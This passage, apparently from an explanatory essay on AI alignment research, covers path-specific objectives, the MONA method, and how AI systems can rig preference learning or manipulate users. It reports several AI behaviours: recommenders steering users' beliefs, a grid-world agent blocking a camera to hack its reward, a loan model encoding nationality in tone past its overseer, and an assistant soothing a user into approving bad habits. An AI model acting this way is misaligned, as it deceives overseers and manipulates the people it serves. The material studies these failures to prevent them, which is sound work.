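If the default is the apolitical post, the system no longer gains from agitating people, so it shows the apolitical post. If the default is the political post, the score is calculated as if people were already agitated, and the system keeps exploiting that agitation. A company that used its existing feed as the default could therefore preserve whatever that feed had already done to its users.

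Designers can't observe how the delicate state would have evolved under the default, so they have to estimate it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways:

| Estimate | Method | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Simulate what would happen if a trusted policy made the choices | A good simulation of the whole system, including the people |
| State baseline | Apply a rule for how the state usually changes | Knowledge of how opinions develop naturally |
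| Fixed state | Assume that the state stays as it was | A record of the starting state, and reason to expect little change |

The policy baseline is the most principled of these options, and the others are rough substitutes. Whichever one the designer uses, the estimate must not depend on the agent's actions, even indirectly, or the agent will again have an incentive to steer what it learns.

Several of the other remedies are special cases of path-specific objectives. Judging plans by the current reward function and freezing a model of the user both assume a fixed state. Counterfactual learning uses a policy baseline for the reward function, and so does decoupled approval, whose baseline is a second sample from the agent's own policy. The reward-tampering remedies also assumed that the delicate state has no direct effect on the rest of the world. Path-specific objectives don't need that assumption,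 so they avoid Kasirzadeh and Evans's objection that opinions leave traces in the click record.

### Effects that no experiment can measure

If an agent makes only one decision, experiments can measure the effect that a path-specific objective needs. Over several steps they generally can't, however much data the designer collects. Suppose today's posts persuade someone to come back tomorrow. The system should get credit for the extra clicks that the return visit leads to, but not for changing the person's opinions by showing them more posts. To separate these effects, an experimenter would need to see how many clicks the person makes if they come back but have the opinions of someone who stayed away, which is impossible because no real person can do both.

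Programmers can calculate this in a simulation by running the same person through both versions and combining the results. Outside a simulation, the designer has to add assumptions about how the two versions relate, and experiments can't fully check them. An estimate that doesn't depend on the agent's action removes the incentive to control the delicate state even if the estimate is inaccurate, but the agent may then optimise for people who don't exist.

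### An ice cream and a news site

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way takes too long and earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river, and the agent can knock them into the water.

A standard agent pushes the person aside and gets a reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its plans as if the person will stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them. It takes the long way and gets a reward of 1. The lower reward is intended, because the reward function leaves out something that matters.

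Farquhar and colleagues also tested a path-specific agent that acts at random 10% of the time. It sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident, and then takes the short way because the path is clear. This raises its average to 1.43 points. They count this flexibility as an advantage, because the agent responds to changes it had no motive to cause. But the objective gives it no reason to help the person out of the water.

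In this small world, a designer could subtract points for pushing people. With a penalty of 11, the standard agent's plan would be worth −1, while the long way would still be worth 1. Path-specific objectives are meant for cases where nobody can write such a penalty.

The second experiment reran Krueger's simulated news site. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the site, reasoning that a site may fairly earn loyalty through good service. They changed only the score the outer loop uses to select recommenders. The new score measured how well each recommender would have done if users' interests had stayed as they began, changed as they would under random recommendations, or shifted slightly towards each user's favourite topic.

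Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in users' interests, and the policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the others. Accuracy fell only slightly, loyalty changed as much as before, and training time rose by less than 15%. Krueger's remedy, moving recommenders between copies of the site, reduced drift at first because it slowed learning. By the end it had increased drift, because the recommenders had become more accurate.

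None of the methods stopped the drift. The simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Accurate recommendations changed them more, because they kept showing users the same topics. A system can therefore change people a lot even when it gains nothing by doing so.

### When removing the incentive is not enough

A path-specific objective therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays closed under random fumbling and even when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face pressure from many directions and can think for themselves.

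Evidence from real feeds gives some reason to doubt this. Seven weeks of X's algorithmic feed moved some users' political views, and the shift remained when they switched the algorithm off. Nobody has shown that this shift helped the algorithm meet its objective. If the shift was a side effect, a path-specific objective might not have prevented it.

A harmful side effect can also be systematic. Suppose the posts that people find most interesting, given what they already believe, are also the ones most likely to radicalise them. A recommender that was not designed to influence anyone's beliefs would still show those posts, because they get the most clicks. A designer can prove that a state is unstable by finding one ordinary behaviour that harms it, but no comparable test proves that it is stable. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the earlier remedies also depend on stability, although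 the people who proposed those remedies had not said so.

The designer must also measure the delicate state, which is hard when it consists of someone's beliefs, and decide what belongs in it, which is partly an ethical decision. In the rerun of the news site, loyalty was left out of the delicate state, so the recommenders could still gain by driving away the readers they predicted badly. A designer who objected to that would have to include loyalty too, and estimate how loyal each reader would have been to a site that wasn't trying to keep them.

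## Choosing which preferences to serve when people change

A designer can remove every incentive to rig the learning process and still not know what the system should do, because people want different things at different times. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for junk food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Both requests are sincere and the assistant has recorded both correctly, but it can't follow one without overriding the other.

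The example comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues. The problem gets worse if the assistant can influence Alice. If training rewards the assistant for her later satisfaction, soothing her worries about health may earn more reward than encouraging her to eat well. She would then eat badly, feel fine about it, and approve of what the assistant did, even though it would have horrified her earlier self.

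The redesigns that protect the learning process already involve a choice about which preferences to serve, though it is usually implicit. An agent that judges plans by the current reward function serves the person's current preferences, while one that uses a path-specific objective with a policy baseline serves the preferences the person would have developed without the system.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence from psychology and economics that people's preferences change often. When two rewards are both far off, people plan to wait for the better one, then switch to the earlier one as it gets close. After making a choice, they often come to value what they chose more and what they rejected less, especially if their preferences were weak. The wording of a question can also shape the answer. People look more favourably on a medical treatment when they hear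 how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. Sometimes there may be no settled preference for a learning process to uncover.

### A model with more than one reward function

Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probabilities of what each action leads to, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's *cognitive state*, written $\theta$. It covers anything about the person that affects how they judge events, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Their "dynamic reward" process has these parts:

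- a set of world states $s$, a set of cognitive states $\theta$ and a set of actions $a$
- a rule $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ for how likely each action is to lead to each new state of the world and of the person
- a reward function $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ for every cognitive state

In any cognitive state, a person can judge any event, including events that happen while they are in a different state. For instance, a sober person can have firm views about how a friend should treat them when they are drunk.

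A case is *normatively ambiguous* if there is no policy that the person would judge best in every cognitive state they could reach. If there is such a policy, the designer can use it. Otherwise, someone has to decide which state's judgements to follow.

In this model, a policy influences a person if it makes any sequence of cognitive states more or less likely than it would be under a baseline policy of doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. This definition is broader than that of an instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects. It also depends on what "doing nothing" means, which is unclear for a news feed that has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

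A designer who counts the person's cognitive state as part of the world, and uses one reward function that depends on it, still has to choose which cognitive state to use when evaluating each event. The most natural answer is the current one, but it is one of several possible answers.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, or remains one. If it leaves him alone, he stays as he is or goes back to how he was. Each version of Bob scores each step as follows:

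| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob currently wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he did become one, he would want the system always to show it to him. It is therefore unclear which preference the system should serve.

Suppose the system adds up rewards as Bob gives them at the time. Over $H$ steps, leaving him alone earns $10H$. Showing him conspiracy theories costs 100 on the first step, while he still objects, and earns 100 on every step after that:

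| Steps | Always leave him alone | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influence starts to pay at three steps.

Even if these numbers are right, concluding that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist assumes that 100 points from one Bob are worth the same as 100 from the other, which philosophers and economists dispute. The present Bob could protect himself by giving a more extreme score, but the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own, and neither would have a reason to stop.

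Another example from Carroll and colleagues is a stronger objection to adding up rewards this way. A person at first scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50, while influencing the person for nine steps and stopping on the last earns 185. The system therefore influences the person, even though both versions of them unambiguously prefer inaction, merely because the influenced version gives everything higher scores.

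We can't decide which Bob to serve from the scores alone either. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is energised, she scores the nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. These scores are the same as Bob's, but here many people would side with the person the system creates, while others would say the trainer should respect Diana's wish to be left alone. A formula that uses only the scores has to treat Bob and Diana alike. A fuller description could distinguish them, but the designer would have to work out in advance everything that matters morally and get people to report it accurately.

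### Derek, who wanted to be a poet

Judging everything by the person's initial preferences would protect Bob but not Derek, whose example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and score each step of it at −10.

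An assistant that maximises reward as the original Derek would judge it makes him a poet and keeps him one permanently. It ignores the scores he gives as an unhappy poet, so its policy would be the same if he scored his life at −1,000. The assistant also has a reason to change Derek's preferences, even though the change itself earns no reward, because living the life he wanted makes him hate it. An assistant that could never take his misery into account would be hard to defend, even if a lifelong ambition is worth the misery, as some readers may think.

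Serving initial preferences can also lock people into them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and if he drifts back by chance, it converts him again. Asking him what he wants every few months may not help, since he will sincerely ask for more of the same.

An example from the cooking video game Overcooked shows both faults. A hypothetical player comes to enjoy whichever job they do more often, but at first enjoys only delivering plates. Each dish takes three onions and one plate, so a player who enjoys adding onions can get more enjoyment per dish. A robot partner that maximises enjoyment as it happens would block the plates until the player learns to like adding onions. A partner that serves the player's initial taste would stop the player from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when doing so would raise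 the team's score.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, $R_\theta$ stands for the score that cognitive state $\theta$ gives to what happens at step $t$. The person starts in $\theta_0$, is in $\theta_t$ at step $t$ and ends in $\theta_H$. The policy $\pi_0$ is to do nothing.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Best case for it | How it fails |
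|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | $E\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$ | The person living through a moment should judge it | The system gains by turning people into ones who give higher scores |
| Final | $E\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$ | People often judge better in hindsight | The system can change the judge before the verdict |
| Initial | $E\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$ | Changing the judge earns nothing | It can lock people in or make them miserable |
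| Natural-shift | $E\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_0)\, R_\theta$ | It allows for changes that would have happened anyway | It gives up on helping people improve beyond those changes, and can still cause harmful ones |
| Constrained | The real-time sum, using only policies under which the person changes as they would under $\pi_0$ | It rules out influence completely | Often little is left except inaction |
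| Myopic | $E[R_{\theta_t}]$ for the current step only | The system gains nothing from later changes | Some influence pays at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged | $E\sum_t R_{\theta^*}$ for one chosen $\theta^*$ | It works if $\theta^*$ is the right judge | Somebody has to choose $\theta^*$, and serving it can still change the person for the worse |
| Unambiguously desirable | A policy that every reachable $\theta$ scores at least as high as $\pi_0$, and that nobody can improve for one $\theta$ without making it worse for another | No version of the person loses by the system's existence | Often only inaction qualifies |

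Some of these objectives are close to what developers already use. Recommenders trained on long-run engagement roughly maximise real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles the final objective, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when flattery or concealment in the answer may already have affected their judgement. The same training looks myopic if each answer counts as a single step. These comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, such as the system being able to tell which cognitive state a person is in, whereas real training data mix the judgements of many people in many moods.

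The next table gives the best policy under seven of the objectives. It leaves out the privileged objective, whose results depend on the chosen judge. In the clickbait example, users prefer clickbait at first, but it leaves them disillusioned with the feed. Bob's column applies when there are at least three steps, and the clickbait column when there are at most two.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | News or clickbait |
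|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Show conspiracy theories | Leave him alone | News, with clickbait on the last step |
| Final | Show conspiracy theories | Make him a poet until the last step, then stop | News |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
| Natural-shift | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
| Constrained | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
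| Unambiguously desirable | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

With Bob, the final objective goes wrong in only one step. The system converts him, and the new Bob scores his conversion at 100, whereas the old Bob would have scored being left alone at 10.

Two objectives avoid trouble in all three columns, but only because the agent does nothing. Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, so under these objectives the agent would also leave her on the couch. Under the real-time and final objectives, the agent gets her off the couch but also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

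The unambiguously desirable objective permits some influence. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant could persuade Taylor either way. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst, so the assistant may persuade Taylor to take up either career. The objective doesn't compare one version's points with another's, so a version of Taylor can't get more weight by using bigger numbers.

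The drawback is that every reachable version of the person can veto a plan, including versions that only manipulation could produce. For example, a plan to make Bob better at spotting false claims would have to satisfy the conspiracy theorist he might have become.

### How far ahead the system should plan

Some researchers have recommended short planning horizons to prevent influence, and others have recommended long ones. Carroll and colleagues explain how both can be right, using a constructed example. A system can leave a person alone and earn 1 point per step, or it can influence them. If it influences them, it loses 10 points on each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. The influence takes effect only after the first step.

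| Horizon in steps | Leave alone | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Not yet possible |
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

A longer horizon first makes the influence possible. From 6 steps, the influence is also worthwhile for the system, because there is enough time to make up for the initial loss. From 16 steps, it is no longer worthwhile, because the horizon also covers the point where the benefits run out.

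A longer horizon helps with clickbait, which gets more clicks today but erodes users' trust in the feed. A system that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, and avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a horizon long enough to capture the loss of trust may also be long enough for the system to learn to cultivate addictive use. Carroll and colleagues even construct a case in which influence benefits the system at every odd horizon and never at an even one, though such a case is unlikely in practice.

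They also prove a theorem about long horizons under real-time reward. It requires that:

- the set of possible situations is finite and actions have no random effects
- the person has only two cognitive states, an original one and an influenced one
- a particular action, in a situation the system can reach, moves the person from the first to the second, and nothing moves them back
- the best average reward per step without influence is lower, by some fixed margin, than an average the system can achieve after influencing the person

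Every optimal policy then influences the person if the horizon is long enough, because getting the person to change loses a limited number of points, while the gain afterwards keeps growing. If the change loses 500 points and then brings in 2 more per step, the gain makes up for the loss after 250 steps. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, who goes back to normal when the system leaves him alone, although similar arithmetic applies to him. It also doesn't imply that the influence is bad, since a good teacher's influence could meet the same conditions.

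A recommender designed with a short horizon may still act as if it plans further ahead. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would go on watching in that session. That prediction depends on which videos the recommender will show later, so each choice is less short-sighted than it looks. Each time engineers retrain the system on the previous version's results, it improves its choices given how that version behaved. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this leads to the same policy as planning for the whole session. Accurate predictions are hard to get, and platforms also filter and rerank what they show, so nobody knows how closely real recommenders approach that policy. To estimate how far ahead a recommender effectively plans, a designer can start with the longest period its metrics cover.

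### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

MONA, the method that removed coded references to nationality from a language model's notes, tries to get the benefits of both horizons. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". With $r^I$ for an action's immediate reward and $r^A$ for the overseer's estimate of its later usefulness, the rule in each situation $s$ is:

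$$\text{choose } a \text{ to maximise } r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

An overseer who expects clickbait to make users trust a feed less can rate the clickbait poorly right away, so the system doesn't have to discover the loss of trust by planning ahead. The system also isn't rewarded for slowly building a habit in users that the overseer would not have approved.

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in an unwanted way through several steps that wouldn't work separately. They varied the horizon in a small grid world where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. The agent earns a point per box, but a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent can score more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. With a horizon of one step and good approval, the agent pushed in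 a single box as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, they found horizons at which it did so without blocking the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA's short-sighted agent finds an optimal policy if the approval score is exactly the future reward that an optimal policy would collect. If the score comes from an imperfect expert, the agent does at least as well as the expert. With realistic approval, it would struggle to find anything like "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

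Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval that depends on outcomes. In the loan experiment, they replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task. The agent then learned to describe applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone, and the frozen copy picked up on the tone. Nationality was affecting the decisions again, even though the agent was still optimising only one step.

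Real overseers will often be trained models, which is harder than the ideal case. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this on the camera task by replacing ideal approval with a learned model's predictions. In the original experiment's released neural-network results, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA with ideal approval never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with learned approval also never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed at the task. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so they may have needed more training. An agent that has barely learned the task has also had little chance to learn to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

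MONA doesn't settle whose preferences count. An overseer who thinks Bob would be better off as a conspiracy theorist can approve each step of his conversion, and one who admires poets can approve each step of turning Derek into a poet. In effect, the overseer's judgement becomes the privileged reward function. That may still be an improvement, because the overseer can at least be asked to justify the choice.

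### Accepting reasonable trade-offs

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no objective that is right in every setting. Their examples are tiny and use payoffs they chose themselves, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Their model also gives the designer far more information than any real designer has, including every reward function the person could have and exactly how each action would change the person. Choosing an objective is still hard with all that information, so better reward learning alone won't settle the choice.

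A designer can insist on policies that no version of the person would object to and accept that the system will often do nothing, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. The right balance probably depends on the product. People go to a tutor or a therapist in order to change, so a tutoring system that avoided all influence would be useless, but few people open a news feed hoping that it will change their politics. If no action would be acceptable to every version of the person, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether to build the system at all.

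They are cautiously optimistic because people already help each other under the same conditions. Parents, teachers and friends influence what others want without any theory of which version of a person to serve, often in ways that most of us find acceptable. Similarly, countries hold elections even though voting theorists have proved that no method of combining people's preferences meets every reasonable demand. Kanwal and Tran likewise point out that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose. They want designers to govern how an AI system changes people's preferences over time, for example by checking that people endorse the changes on reflection. That requires a standard for telling legitimate influence from manipulation, which a reward function alone can't provide.

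## Telling inference from manipulation

When an agent asks people what they want, it may learn the answer, distort it, or change what they want. In an invented example, a drinks machine serves each user one cup. Half the users want tea and half want coffee, and the machine can't tell them apart without asking. Tea is easier to make, so the machine earns 10 points for serving tea to someone who wants it and 6 for serving coffee to someone who wants it. The wrong drink earns nothing. The machine can ask a neutral question, such as "What would you like?", or a leading one, such as "You'll have tea, won't you?"

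Everyone answers the neutral question truthfully. The machine becomes certain of tea for half its users and certain of coffee for the rest, so the probability it assigns to tea still averages 0.5. Its expected score is 8 points per user.

The leading question makes 40% of the coffee drinkers say "tea" out of politeness, so 70% of all users say it. A machine that takes answers at face value therefore assigns tea an average probability of 0.7. It expects 8.8 points, so it prefers the leading question. It earns only 6.8 when scored by what users wanted, because a fifth of users get the wrong drink. This learning process is riggable because the expected reward function depends on which question the machine asks.

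A machine that knows about the politeness draws a different conclusion. Of every 70 users who say "tea", only 50 want it, and everyone who says "coffee" wants coffee:

$$P(\text{wants tea} \mid \text{says tea}) = \frac{0.5}{0.7} \approx 0.714, \qquad P(\text{wants tea} \mid \text{says coffee}) = 0.$$

The machine's average belief after the leading question is $0.7 \times 0.714 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.5$, the same as before. But it learns less from that question than from the neutral one and expects a lower score, 6.8 points, so it asks the neutral one.

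Now suppose the leading question really converts those 40% of coffee drinkers, and they want tea by the time they answer. The average belief of 0.7 is then accurate. Whether the machine has rigged its learning depends on which preference it is supposed to serve. If it is supposed to serve what users wanted before the question, moving to 0.7 is rigging. If it is supposed to serve whatever they want when the cup arrives, it has made no mistake, and its reward function is a fixed rule that no question can alter. But it still gains by converting people, so the path test on a causal diagram would flag it.

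| What the leading question does | How the machine treats the answer | Belief in tea after "tea" | Average belief in tea | Points it expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorts answers | Takes it at face value | 1 | 0.7 | 8.8 |
| Distorts answers | Allows for the politeness | 0.714 | 0.5 | 6.8 |
| Converts people | Serves the later preference | 1 | 0.7 | 8.8 |
| Converts people | Serves the earlier preference | 0.714 | 0.5 | 6.8 |

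Users give the same answers in all four cases, so their answers to the leading question can't show whether it distorted what they said or changed what they wanted. To find out, someone would have to ask the same people again with a neutral question and see whether those who had answered out of politeness now say they prefer coffee.

### Correcting for a leading question

A learner can allow for a bias only if it knows how large the bias is. If the machine assumes that only 20% of coffee drinkers give in, its belief after hearing "tea" is 0.833, and its average belief is actually 0.583. The machine still calculates an average of 0.5, so it would pass a test that relied on its own beliefs. It expects 7.4 points from the leading question, so it has no motive to ask it. But if its programmers chose that wording, the machine would serve too much tea even though it never tried to steer anyone.

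This problem arises when recommender systems show people a predicted rating. In the laboratory experiments in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, viewers rated television programmes just after watching them, and their ratings shifted towards the one the system displayed. The shift depended on how reliable they thought the system was. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* points out that such ratings then contaminate the data used for later recommendations, and proposes an algorithm that adjusts them afterwards. This correction is right if the displayed rating only distorted what viewers reported, but it would erase a real change if the rating made them like the programme more.

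Influencing answers can also make inference more accurate. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short clips of a vehicle that gains and loses points as it moves. In some pairs, one clip earns more points while the other shows better driving decisions. A learning algorithm has to assume which of these people are judging, and it learns the wrong reward function if the assumption is wrong. The researchers therefore tried to make people's judgements fit the assumption, without changing what people valued. Showing people the relevant calculations worked well, as did training them. Changing only the question had significant effects for some assumptions and settings but not others. The aim was to make answers easier to interpret, whereas the drinks machine is trying to get one particular answer.

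### When asking creates the preference

All of this assumes that people had a preference before anyone asked. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that they sometimes don't, and that asking is itself an intervention. People can express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them, and on the order of survey questions.

Suppose 30% of the machine's users want tea, 30% want coffee, and 40% have no preference until they hear the question, then sincerely want whichever drink the machine mentions first. If the machine asks "Tea or coffee?", its average belief that a user wants tea will be 0.7. If it asks "Coffee or tea?", the average will be 0.3. The process is riggable, but the machine can't correct its belief about the undecided users, because they had no earlier preference to recover. A designer can stop the steering by tossing a coin to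 set the order, which brings the average to 0.5, but what the undecided users want then depends on the coin.

Evidence that ordinary questions change people is fairly weak. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found that asking people about their intentions shifted their later behaviour by 0.24 standard deviations, and by more when the behaviour was socially desirable or easy. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) found a much smaller effect of 0.06 across 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 people. In the six preregistered trials, the estimate was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The trials measured behaviour such as flossing or getting a vaccination, so they could have missed changes in preferences. Their questionnaires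 also weren't written by a system that had learned which questions change people most.

Showing people a false record of their own answers may have a stronger effect. During a Swedish general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013) secretly altered people's answers to a political survey so that the answers appeared to support the opposing side, then asked people to explain their views. People noticed at most 22% of the altered answers. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017) ran a similar experiment in Argentina and, unlike the Swedish team, found no change in how people intended to vote. Their participants were less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change.

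These results cast some doubt on a safeguard that Ashton and Franklin (2022) suggest in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. The recommender would tell users what it has inferred they like, such as musicals from the 1970s, so that they could correct it. But some users may accept a mistaken description and start to defend it.

Researchers can also mistake learning about a preference for changing it. *Does choice change preferences?* explains that psychologists spent over 50 years studying whether difficult choices change preferences, using an experimental design that can show a change even when preferences are stable. People's first ratings are imprecise. If someone rates two items equally and then picks one, they may have liked it slightly better all along, and a second rating will tend to show this. The choice then appears to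 have created a preference that it only revealed. Some of the evidence that people come to value whatever they choose is therefore weaker than it seems.

### What the system gains and intends

Even a designer who knows exactly how a system changes people has to decide which changes are acceptable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

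A designer can check whether the expected result is the same under every policy without deciding what is good for anyone. But because this requirement covers only averages, a question that converted 40% of tea drinkers to coffee and 40% of coffee drinkers to tea would pass. The requirement can also rule out good influence. A maths tutor that is supposed to serve what pupils enjoy at the end of the year will fail the requirement, because good lessons change what pupils enjoy.

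Existing definitions of manipulation depend on four concepts, according to a review by Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Incentives matter for prevention because the researchers expect training to cause a significant portion of the manipulation that AI systems learn. But a system can also manipulate people without gaining anything from it, for example if a language model imitates manipulative passages in novels. And some products are meant to change people, such as a system that puts maths exercises in the most effective order.

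Intent separates a systematic pattern from an accident. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They don't mean that the system has a mind, and they hold designers responsible either way. One possible test is to change the effects of an action and see whether the system adapts. If the leading question started pushing people towards coffee and the drinks machine then stopped asking it, that would suggest the machine had been using the question to push them towards tea. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses a similar notion of intent to interpret the law's phrase "purposefully manipulative techniques".

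The maths tutor would show intent on this test too, since a good tutor changes exercises that stop working. The criterion can also miss recklessness. Carroll and colleagues cite an argument that people can manipulate others without being aware of any intention to do so, as long as they pursue their aim without caring how they achieve it.

### Whether people know, and whether it hurts them

People can't consent to influence they don't know about, and they may fail to resist it. Carroll and colleagues therefore consider covertness a likely requirement for manipulation. Influence that people know about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

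Ashton and Franklin reject the requirement, because someone can be manipulated while knowing about it and understanding how it works. A viewer may know that a video service starts the next episode automatically to keep people watching, and still watch until three in the morning. Conversely, a therapist may not tell a patient about a technique because doing so would spoil its effect, and a patient who came for help may not object. It is also unclear whether people need to know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or just that it is operating. Asking people whether a system influenced them can bias their answers, because people tend to agree with what a question suggests.

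Most people want to prevent harm, and if only harm matters, a leading question that converts people to tea is no concern as long as they enjoy tea just as much as what they drank before. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. But this requires a baseline for comparison, which for a news feed could be random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's feed or no feed.

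Helpful influence can be objectionable as well. Far more people register as organ donors if the form signs them up unless they object, partly because changing a default takes effort. The result saves lives, but people can be registered without having thought about donation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many ethicists consider manipulation harmful in itself, because manipulated people aren't in control of their own behaviour.

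Some researchers judge influence by whose interests it serves. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that tells someone to stand up because their vital signs suggest a health risk, and another that gives the same advice mainly to satisfy an insurer's rules. The paper says the second case may be exploitative. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots, similarly objects to influence when the designer's aims displace what users would want on reflection. This criterion explains why identical advice can seem acceptable from one source and suspect from another. It is less helpful when interests overlap, as they do for most commercial products. If standing up is good for both the user and the insurer, the insurer's motive doesn't make it bad advice.

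### Whether the person agrees to the change

Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually gave him the taste would help him, while one that protected his dislike would keep him from changing a preference he doesn't want. They call his wish a *meta-preference*, a preference about one's own preferences. People also have preferences about how they change, and may welcome learning a taste by experience but not having an advertiser instil it.

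Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender ask for consent before showing something that would change a user, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. The system would have to predict how each recommendation would change each user, which few can do reliably. Carroll and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, in which Facebook could ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month and recommend content accordingly. They note that a platform may lose money by following the answers, and that respecting some meta-preferences might be unethical.

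A system can also manipulate meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin say that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they concede that a recommender could change users' meta-preferences first and then change their ordinary preferences with their approval. Asking people afterwards whether they approve of the influence has the same weakness. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Alice approved of the assistant that had soothed her worries about health, but its influence had produced her approval, so her approval can't show that the influence was legitimate.

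Requiring agreement both before and after the change would stop Alice's assistant. It would also stop a teacher who teaches a bored pupil to love algebra, since the pupil would have refused beforehand.

Another approach is to judge a preference change by how it came about, which avoids having to decide whether the new preference is better than the old one. Suppose one person cooks mushrooms a different way each week until they enjoy them, while another acquires the taste in a cult that controls what they eat and whom they meet. Both now like mushrooms, but only the first directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or reversed it. Someone who picks up the taste from a feed of cookery videos falls in between, since they can close the app but didn't set out to change.

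The ability to stop isn't always desirable, though. A person entering addiction treatment may expect to weaken and ask the staff to ignore any later request for the drug. Children don't choose to go to school and can't leave when they like, yet most people think schools may legitimately shape children's values.

### Limits on how much a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting the amount of influence. This is useful when nobody can tell good changes from bad ones in advance, because a limit at least contains the damage. Let $\theta_t$ be a person's preferences at step $t$, $\pi$ the system's policy, $\pi_0$ a baseline policy, and $d$ a measure of distance. The system's influence at step $t$ is

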